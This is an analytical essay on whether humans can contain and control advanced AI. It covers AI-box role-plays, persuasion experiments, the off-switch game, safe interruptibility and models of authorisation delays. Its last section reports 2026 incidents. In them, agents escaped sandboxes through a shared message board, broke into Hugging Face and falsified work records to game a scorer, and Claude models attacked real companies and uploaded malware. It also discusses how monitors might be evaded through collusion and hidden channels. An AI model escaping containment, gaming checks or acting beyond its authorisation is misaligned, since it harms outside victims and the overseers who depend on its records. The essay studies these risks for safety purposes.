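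These five games are very little evidence. The gatekeepers were hardly a random sample, and the players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded them. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his own page, but they do count against the claim that no words could change a determined person's mind. However, the gatekeepers knew they were talking to a human and that nothing dangerous would get out, which probably made it easier to give in. A real superintelligence, on the other hand, might argue far better than Yudkowsky.

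The rules Yudkowsky wrote up after the second game also give the AI a weak opponent, a single person who has sole power to release it, must keep talking, and may not consult anyone. A laboratory can require several people to agree to a release, and can give that power only to people who don't talk to the system. Yudkowsky listed games with a committee of gatekeepers as a possible variant. But a committee doesn't help if the system never asks to be released and instead gives its readers advice that serves its own purposes.

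Experiments on persuasion are more informative. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a two-option quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer. People gave the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was pushing it, and 35.4% of the time when a human paid to persuade them was. Some of them would have got those questions wrong anyway. The model's influence faded during the quiz, while the humans' did not. People resisted the deception more often than not, but that is not enough for a gatekeeper if one failure is irreversible.

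*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports that several leading models could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, so the truth does not seem to give people much protection against false claims. Telling the models to use only accurate information sharply reduced the harm. This instruction is useful against people who misuse a well-behaved model, but an isolated, misaligned model might ignore it.

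*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the gatekeeper's situation. In it, 120 people made decisions with help from an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. In one task, a coding assistant tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. Across the four tasks, people made the choice that served the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, not trained security staff, and some would have made the same choice unprompted. Still, the model was able to get more access than it should have had just by seeming helpful with a job the person wanted done.

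### Whether capability favours the confined side

Schroeder de Witt claims that better AI helps confined agents more than it helps their overseer, even though a laboratory can use AI to watch as well as to work. Agents become more valuable as they get better at planning, programming and understanding others, and the same skills help them to signal covertly. The overseer mostly gets better at reading messages, probing for hidden channels and reducing channel capacity. Agents can respond by obfuscating their messages, checking whom they are dealing with to avoid probes, and sending only what matters most when capacity is limited.

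This argument rests on reasoning about how the two jobs work rather than on measurement, and it seems to underrate the overseer. Better AI has also made it easier to prove that isolation software is correct, which can remove some channels instead of leaving them to be monitored. The laboratory also decides what data the agent sees, who reads its output and what form that output takes. An overseer can alter messages as well as read them. Schroeder de Witt grants that no known method for hiding messages is guaranteed to survive deliberate alteration, but replies that agents could resend what was lost, and that rewording everything makes the output less useful.

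Wachowiak and colleagues tested whether an older, weaker model could protect people from manipulation by a stronger adversary model. The weaker model, called a "warden", read the conversation and privately warned the user of manipulation, but could not block anything. With a warden, people made the choice the adversary wanted 30.4% of the time, down from 65.4% without one. In more than 16,000 simulated conversations, with other models in place of the people, wardens cut the adversaries' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%.

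The result counts against any general rule that the more capable side must win. It doesn't refute Schroeder de Witt, because the manipulation happened in plain language that the warden could read. The adversary's instructions were to pursue its goal and stay in character, and one that had practised against the warden might have done better. The warden also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice when the assistant was honest, partly because it treated ordinary discussion of pros and cons as steering.

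Present evidence supports Schroeder de Witt's claim more strongly for hidden messages between AI systems than for attempts to win over a person. A laboratory has a better chance of keeping up if it can keep its agents' output in plain language and away from other copies of them.

### Systems that know nothing about people

The manipulation problem would largely disappear if the system had never learned about people. A program that learns Go only by playing against itself can become far better than any human without learning that humans exist. Designers might be able to do the same for mathematics or some parts of engineering. If the system also ran without a clock, a network connection or any source of randomness, it would have almost nothing to measure except the data its designers had supplied.

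Mathematics suits this approach especially well because a machine can check the output. Suppose a boxed system writes a formal proof, a proof checker accepts it, and the laboratory deletes the proof and keeps only the fact that the theorem is true. The output is one bit, and as long as the checker is sound, the system can't get a false theorem accepted and could only withhold a proof it had found. This avoids the problem with the reactor question, where nobody can check the answer before acting on it. But mathematicians usually want to read a proof to understand why the theorem holds, and a long proof is a much wider channel than a single bit.

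Boxing is therefore easier than the role-plays suggest, at least for this kind of work. But such a system could do only a small part of what people want from AI. It could not take requests in ordinary English, because it could learn English only from text that people wrote, which is full of information about them. This restriction rules out every current language model. Curing a disease requires knowledge of human biology. Designing a better computer chip requires knowledge of today's factories, materials and tools, from which a capable system could infer much about the people who built them. The system also could not handle negotiation, law or politics. Even the choice and format of mathematical problems would give it some information about whoever set them.

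The system would also need a secure sandbox, and ordinary ones may not contain agents that are skilled at hacking. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, will not hold such an agent. A system trained only on pure mathematics would know less about computers, but one that writes software has to know a lot about them.

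Companies have so far mostly chosen usefulness over isolation. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and the company's developers get more done because of it. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. It also says that holding an agent back sacrifices more useful work as the agent becomes able to do the job of a person or a whole team. The pressure to loosen isolation is therefore likely to be greatest for the most capable systems, which could also do the most harm with the added access.

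## Whether people could direct a system more intelligent than they are

A company that gives an agent wide access can no longer rely on isolation, so it relies on people's ability to direct the agent. Researchers disagree about whether people could still do this if the agent were much more intelligent than they are. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier paper by Yampolskiy, argues that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. Company boards are a partial counterexample, since they often direct scientists who are cleverer than their members. But those scientists think at about the same speed as the board, need a salary and cannot copy themselves, so they are a poor guide to a superintelligence.

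### Aguirre's argument

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that humanity is on course to build superintelligent systems that nobody could control. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have meaningful control over a system only if they can understand it (comprehensibility), change its goals (goal modification), keep it within limits (behavioural boundaries), overrule it (decision override) and stop it in a crisis (emergency shutdown).
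2. Control is inherently adversarial. It puts people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and they would lose whatever constraints they started with.
3. Even with perfect alignment, the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control either impossible or meaningless.
4. Companies are developing AI amid competitive races and economic pressure to delegate, and AI systems might also spread on their own. These conditions undermine strong controls.
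5. Therefore, people will not have meaningful control over superintelligence.

The premise about adversaries covers a superintelligence whose goals conflict with its overseers' goals, and the premise about speed and depth covers one whose goals don't. Competitive pressure could explain why companies fail to install good controls, but it doesn't affect whether good controls are possible.

Aguirre's conclusion also concerns where present practice leads, and it does not prove that control is impossible. Aguirre allows that developers might in theory reach controlled superintelligence by building formally verified systems with extreme care and making them more capable gradually, but this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. *Keep the Future Human*, an earlier essay by Aguirre, explains what strict control of a powerful system would involve. People would stay closely involved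 in important decisions, and any limit on what the system does alone would come with a guarantee, meaning a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. One possible guarantee is a mathematical proof that a person can shut the system down.

The five properties require very different amounts of understanding. A patient can refuse an operation without following the surgeon's reasoning, and an engineer can cut the power to a computer without knowing what it is computing. Changing a system's goals requires more understanding, because somebody has to check that the system has adopted the new ones. If meaningful control requires all five properties, people could lack it and still be able to stop the system, which would be very valuable. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that act autonomously in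 new situations or take irreversible actions. For example, restoring an agent's files from a backup does not recall the emails it has sent.

### The off-switch game

The premise that control is adversarial rests on the observation that a system can rarely finish a task once somebody has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, argues that even innocuous goals can lead to self-preservation and power-seeking. Developers may also unknowingly give a system the wrong goal. They may define the goal badly, or define it well but produce a system that behaves correctly on the training examples while pursuing something else. In both cases people would want to correct the system, and the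 system would have a reason to prevent them.

That reason can disappear if the system is unsure what people want, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their model has one person and one robot, which is considering an action. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how good the action is.

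Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its choices then have these values:

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

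Waiting is best because the person presses the switch only when the action is bad. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, since a press shows that the action is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a person who always judges correctly. Waiting beats the robot's next best choice by

min(p × G, q × L),

where p is the probability that the action is good, G is the average gain if it is good, q is the probability that it is bad, and L is the average loss if it is bad. In the example this is min(6, 8) = 6. The advantage can never be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

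Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

This is better than switching off as long as e is below 6/14, or about 0.43, so the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong two times in five.

However, this robot expects its action to do harm on balance, so a bad overseer would only lead it to switch itself off. The danger is greater with a confident robot. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so it should wait only if the person errs less than about 18% of the time. If the probability is 0.99, acting is worth 9.7, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, and the threshold drops to about 2%. If the person errs more often than that, a robot that wants only what is best for them would act without waiting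 for their decision.

A superintelligence would probably be confident about many things and have good reason to expect its overseers to make mistakes, so the game is least reassuring in the case that worries Aguirre. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. A superintelligence might consider adults similarly unreliable.

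#### Uncertainty has a price

Designers could try to make the robot less sure of itself. If its beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ²s − |μ|c,

where s measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing an action rises as the action gets better, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty makes the first part larger, provided that the person's decisions still track what is good. If they didn't track it at all, s would be zero and the off switch would be no more informative than a lightning strike.

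But a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the value the robot produced fell as its uncertainty rose above the correct level, and fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, in which a robot that is too certain may resist a person it considers irrational, while one that is too uncertain asks too often to be efficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that with a fallible person, some uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone. Commercial pressure would tempt a company to reduce that uncertainty, because a system that keeps asking permission is slow.

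Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make a generous assumption about human error, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This is reasonable for a household robot, but a superintelligence's most consequential plans might also be the hardest to understand, so its overseers could make their worst mistakes when the most is at stake.

#### What the game assumes about goals

The robot in the game already has the goal its designers would want, which is to serve the person. It lacks only information about what would serve the person best. The game therefore shows that control need not be adversarial, so the premise is false as a general claim about intelligent systems. The game doesn't show how to build a system with that goal, or how to tell whether a trained model has it.

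*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the conditions under which the conflict returns. An agent gains from making a human veto less likely if it treats its goal as settled, can achieve the goal whether or not the person with the veto survives and does well, and does not see an override as evidence about the goal or a way to correct its own mistakes. The robot in the off-switch game has no such incentive because it treats the person's decision as evidence. The conflict therefore depends mainly on whether a system regards human intervention as a correction or an obstacle, and two equally intelligent systems could differ on this.

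Caring about people would not remove the incentive to keep them from using a veto. According to *The Veto Variable*, an agent with human welfare as its goal would have no reason to get rid of people, but it might still reduce the chance that they use the veto, since this need not harm anyone. For example, it could present its plans so attractively that nobody thinks of objecting. Nobody would then press the off switch, even though the switch would still work and a proof that a person can shut the system down would still be correct.

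The game also has only one round, and the person is the robot's only source of information about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. A superintelligence would have many other sources, including everything people have written about their values.

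### Safe interruptibility

Part of getting a system to accept correction (corrigibility) is ensuring that when its operators interrupt it, it does not learn to avoid future interruptions. Yudkowsky (2017) describes this requirement in *Interruptibility*. It matters for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. An interruption usually reduces the agent's reward, so ordinary learning can teach it to avoid whatever leads to one.

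*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a warehouse robot to illustrate how human intervention can change what a system learns. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, the average reward for the outdoor job is 0.5, which is less than for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

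"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes that an interruption should temporarily replace the agent's behaviour instead of appearing to the agent as part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if it were never going to be interrupted again. The chance that an attempt to interrupt the agent takes effect must start below 100% and rise towards it, because an agent that was always interrupted in the same place could never learn what lies beyond it.

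Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, which both keep a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Q-learning updates the table as if the agent will take the best available action next, even if it doesn't. Sarsa uses the action the agent does take next, including any that an interruption forces on it, so interruptions gradually change the table. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible, but Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change, updating the table with an action the agent would have chosen for itself. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that a weaker form of the property holds for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although no real computer could run this agent.

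The proof counts against the idea that a highly capable learner must resist interruption, but it does not carry over easily to current systems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test environment where the agent can take a longer route to step on a button that disables its interruption mechanism. The paper notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of estimated values, are not safely interruptible as they stand, although a simple modification sometimes makes them so. Companies mostly use these methods when they train language models by reinforcement learning.

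A more basic limit is that Orseau and Armstrong assume a correct reward function. If the reward is wrong, a safely interruptible agent will resume pursuing the wrong goal as soon as the interruption ends. The guarantee also concerns what an agent learns from being stopped. A language model's training data includes text about off switches, so an agent built on the model could reason about its own switch without ever having been stopped.

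Being indifferent to interruption is also weaker than aiming to remain correctable. An indifferent agent has no reason to attack its off switch, but it might disable the switch by accident while reorganising a computer system, because it has no reason to protect it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the related problem of scheduled interruptions, where people would want the agent to expect a shutdown and prepare its work accordingly. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted again wouldn't prepare.

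### The slow chief executive

Aguirre also argues that even if developers solved these problems and built a superintelligence that accepts correction, people would still be too slow to direct it. The essay compares people to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly expanding company. While this executive sleeps for what feels like eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or ten forty-hour working weeks.

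In the newsletter *Import AI 435*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) discusses an analogy that compares people directing a more intelligent AI to an executive who takes weeks to answer staff. Even loyal staff can't wait that long for every answer, so they develop well-meaning ways to work around the executive and transfer more and more authority to themselves. Clark finds the analogy quite persuasive, and it is a good description of passive loss of control.

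But the executive keeps some control. Loyal staff will stop a project when told to, although the order may arrive after most of the work is done. The executive can also require a signature for certain actions, such as any payment above a million dollars, and the staff then have to wait for it, however fast they work. The wait is long for them, since they could do more than a week's work in the hour the executive spends thinking, and a signature is of little use if the executive can't understand what it authorises. Still, keeping a veto over a few important actions is much easier than keeping up with everything the staff do.

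Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a capability–control gap as the capability of AI systems minus society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They point out that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have a margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. There is no agreed scale for measuring either AI capability or society's capacity for control, so the useful questions are which actions a system may take, what those actions could lead to, and whether people can intervene in time.

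### Luuk's model

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that intelligence affects the world only through knowledge and permissions. Archimedes was probably as gifted as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements that led to it. An ordinary person who inherits a dictatorship, however, can do enormous harm without much intelligence or knowledge.

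Luuk writes an agent's impact as

IKC + KC + C,

where I is intelligence, K is useful knowledge and C is permissions (Luuk's own term is "control"), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term stands for new discoveries, the second for following known procedures, and the third for what anyone with the same access could do, such as pressing a button. An agent with no permissions has no impact, however intelligent it is.

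The sum can also be written as C × (1 + K + IK). With permissions fixed, raising knowledge and intelligence from nothing to their maximum therefore only triples an agent's impact, while raising permissions from 0.01 to 1 multiplies it by a hundred. This difference follows from how Luuk wrote the formula, so it isn't evidence that permissions matter most. Luuk presents the formula as an accounting device, not a calibrated law. The formula also treats permissions as separate from intelligence, although a clever agent might gain more permissions by hacking or persuasion.

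#### How much faster a more intelligent agent makes discoveries

Luuk's second model concerns discovery. An agent has a pool of hypotheses to test, and a fraction r of them are productive, meaning that testing them leads to progress. Intelligence is the probability b that the agent picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random, and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore b + (1 − b)r. If one agent has intelligence b<sub>1</sub> and a less intelligent one has b<sub>2</sub>, the first finds its next productive hypothesis faster by a factor of

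M = [b<sub>1</sub> + (1 − b<sub>1</sub>)r] / [b<sub>2</sub> + (1 − b<sub>2</sub>)r].

For b<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, b<sub>2</sub> = 0.1 and r = 0.1, this is

M = (0.9 + 0.01) / (0.1 + 0.09) = 0.91 / 0.19 ≈ 4.8.

If each test takes a day, the more intelligent agent needs about 1.1 days on average to make its next advance, and the other needs about 5.3. No amount of intelligence can reduce the average below one day. When every hypothesis is productive, M is 1, because there are no unproductive ones to avoid. As productive hypotheses become rarer, M rises towards its upper limit of b<sub>1</sub>/b<sub>2</sub>, which is 9 here.

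Intelligence gives a large advantage only when most ideas are bad and somebody has to find out which ones are good. In the physical world, that usually takes experiments, which can be slow. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. The need for experiments makes it less plausible that a superintelligence would make a decisive breakthrough within days.

#### Simulations with authorisation delays

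Luuk tested the model with simulated agents searching among 100 real hypotheses and 900 duds. The agents began with a tenth of the real hypotheses confirmed, and had to confirm some hypotheses before they could test others that depended on them. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. In some runs, ten of the hypotheses that most others depended on also required authorisation, so testing them took 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The results below are the average times, over 100 runs, that an agent took to make every improvement open to it.

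| Setting | Ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no delays | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no delays | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that authorisation delays hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is right as a ratio, since in the digital setting the delays made the superintelligent agent 4.9 times slower and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower. But the delays added less time to the superintelligent agent's total, about 41 units compared with about 56 for the ordinary agent. The ratio is large because the superintelligent agent had so little other work to do. Even with delays, it finished well before an ordinary agent that faced none. Delays give overseers time to look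 at what a faster agent is about to do, but they do not slow it to the overseers' speed.

### How far the model answers Aguirre

The ceiling on M depends heavily on how Luuk defines intelligence. Because b is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the value assigned to an ordinary agent determines the greatest possible advantage over it. If an ordinary agent has b = 0.1, a perfect agent can be at most ten times faster. If b = 0.001, the limit is a thousand times. Nobody has measured where people fall on this scale, so the model doesn't provide an estimate of how far a superintelligence could outpace them.

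The definition also leaves out much of what makes a good scientist. An agent in the model can choose which test to run but can't devise a quicker test, learn about several hypotheses from one experiment, or invent an instrument that makes experiments unnecessary. Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest structural commitment and defends it by arguing that a new method needs testing too. That is true, but the method may need testing only once and could then speed up thousands of later experiments. Luuk accepts that better instruments could do this and that the simulations don't capture it.

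The bottleneck is weaker still for digital work. An agent looking for a flaw in a program can try thousands of ideas in the time a chemist takes to prepare one sample, and can run the trials in parallel. Luuk acknowledges this exception and gives examples of actions that could take effect before anyone responds, such as financial transfers at machine speed and changes to cloud systems made with stolen or misused credentials. The proposed remedy is to "put physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or several people's approval before an important digital action. That would slow much of the work companies want to automate, and Luuk expects commercial pressure against it.

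The simulations also assume that no agent can get around an authorisation delay. Aguirre expects a superintelligence to defeat such barriers, so the simulations assume an answer to the main disagreement. Luuk concedes that if every complex system had a flaw that would give a superintelligence the authority it needs, restricting permissions would ultimately be futile and only alignment would be left. But Luuk argues that high intelligence doesn't guarantee that such a flaw exists. An agent would also have to find the flaw, have the access to exploit it, and finish before anyone responded, all of which depend on the particular system. This is a fair reply to the claim that such barriers can never work, but it means that the model can't show that any given set of barriers would hold.

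A system could also get around the barriers by persuading people. Luuk argues that a well-designed organisation does not let one conversation, or one compromised employee, transfer decisive authority. It divides duties between people and confirms important requests through a separate channel. This is a much better defence than the lone gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's role-plays, but it works only if the approvers judge independently. If they all consult copies of the same system, or read the same persuasive summary, several approvals may add little protection over one. In an experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, assistants with hidden goals often achieved them by seeming helpful, which suggests that this is a practical concern even with current models.

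Luuk's model does show that speed and intelligence don't automatically overcome every limit. An agent that needs a physical key or the result of a year-long experiment still has to wait for it. Of the five properties, this supports behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown, at least for actions that have to pass through a barrier. It doesn't support comprehensibility. People who don't understand a plan may be able to block it without being able to improve it, which would restrain the system but fall well short of directing it.

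### Strategies that nobody foresaw

Barriers also have to be in the right places. In a later essay, Carlsmith identifies the main difficulty as superhuman strategies for gaining power. People could not have thought of some of these strategies, so they can't block them in advance. They can't recognise other strategies as harmful even while the system is carrying them out, so watching it doesn't help. A strategy can be of both kinds.

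One response is to permit only a short list of actions. This blocks even unforeseen strategies if they need an action that isn't on the list. It fails against strategies that use only permitted actions, like the payment attacks in Alhindi's experiment. A more useful agent will have a longer list of permitted actions, and so more ways to combine them. Ashby's law of requisite variety also applies here, because an overseer can't prepare a specific response to a disturbance they never thought of.

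Carlsmith describes several problems that make oversight harder, even for overseers who could recognise every harmful strategy. Checking every action may be too expensive. If overseers check a random tenth of an agent's actions, and a harmful strategy needs only three actions, there is about a 73% chance (0.9<sup>3</sup>) that they check none of them. Checking may also be too slow, and an agent could take all its harmful actions before anyone reacts. The agent may work against the safeguards, for example by hiding its abilities during tests. People also still understand little about how a model arrives at its decisions.

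More computing power and faster AI monitors would make oversight cheaper and faster, but they wouldn't help people tell a harmful plan from a harmless one. Carlsmith thinks overseers who can't do this would probably need superhuman help, either to recognise harmful strategies as they unfold or to find and close the openings for them beforehand. That help would have to come from a source they could trust not to be working against them, such as a combination of people and weaker AI systems that is more capable than any of its members alone.

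The same problem arises if the only helpers capable enough are other systems that might be misaligned. An AI monitor could approve a harmful action, or leave a weakness in a system it was supposed to secure. Overseers can test a monitor by planting harmful outputs and seeing whether it reports them. They can also prevent the monitor and the agent it monitors from communicating, so that the two would have to collude successfully on the first attempt. Carlsmith thinks such measures could make collusion harder but calls relying on them "extremely dicey", because two superintelligent systems might find ways to collude that people have not foreseen.

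For this reason, Carlsmith considers limits on a system's options most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent. People are more likely to be able to at least detect these systems' strategies, although a system with uneven abilities could surpass its overseers in hacking, for example, long before it surpassed them in everything else. Carlsmith expects that by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence, developers will also need a mature science of shaping AI systems' motivations. Limits would still be worth having, because a system that is less likely to succeed in breaking them has less reason to try.

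## What the containment failures of 2026 showed

In 2026, limits on what AI systems could reach failed several times at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, although none of these systems was a superintelligence. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of what outsiders know about the break-in comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report the company released with it on 26 August.

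### From a note to a break-in

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The agents running on these models were supposed to work separately, and many had no internet access. But they could download software from an internal package server, which had an internet connection for fetching packages.

On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to get out through the package server and failed. On 12 May, another agent with a missing file left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. Agents in other runs came across such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board.

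In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access. But in early July, the leaders of the company's security response still did not know that the board existed or why the messages mattered.

By then there had been another warning. On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the alert to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The run continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use crashed the server late on 4 July.

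The crash finally led to a security investigation. On 5 July, responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and by the next day they had blocked the flaws they knew about. The rebuilding erased the message board as a side effect. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had a new board and a new way onto the internet.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained production credentials and some internal data. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Over the following days, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports that its customers' data and its products were not affected.

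Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's staff to the agents. They connected the agents with the breach on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Detection took eight days from the start of the intrusion and 54 days from the first internet access.

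In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's control loop failed mainly at the deciding stage. Staff had seen the message board twice before the break-in. In a letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar complains that it let evaluations continue after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI did pause them for about two days after the second alert to make repairs. Casar also asks about reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. He says OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied them.

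OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though OpenAI refined its monitoring with hindsight. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had then stopped the run, which they did not do on 27 June.

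### What the agents were after

OpenAI identifies four patterns of misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. In reward hacking, an agent earns the reward for a task without doing the task as intended.

The clearest numbers are on the agents' persistence. In ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some are probably impossible, because not every flaw can be exploited. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try things outside the task.

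OpenAI traces the unauthorised communication to training that taught agents to share work through an approved tool. The agents seem to have carried the habit into settings without the tool. They also trusted each other too readily. One agent recognised that an attack on Hugging Face was outside its task and held back. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. But some agents refused to join after reading the board, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

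OpenAI also let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack.

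The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI says that one main motive was to look up solutions online. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours of setting up the board, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI confirms that many agents reasoned this way and adds that its scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

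Agents that already have the answers and want to influence the marking are harder to deal with than agents that want the answers, because a laboratory can hide the answers better but still has to mark every test somehow. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others, so wanting a high score for themselves does not fully explain what they did.

Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found that some succeeded on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The false records were nearly always meant for the scorer. Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst examples, an agent submitted a malicious software change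 with a misleading description. The rarity of such motives is reassuring about what the agents wanted, but less so about oversight, since human investigators depend on the same kind of records.

The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

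### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). In August it found a fourth, which the first search had missed. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which Claude had to break into a fictional target. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access.

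| Model | What it did | Effect | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | No more severe than the other three, on a preliminary assessment | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four runs | Took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
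| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to a public registry | 15 systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used one security company's credentials to get further in | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to that company's systems | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

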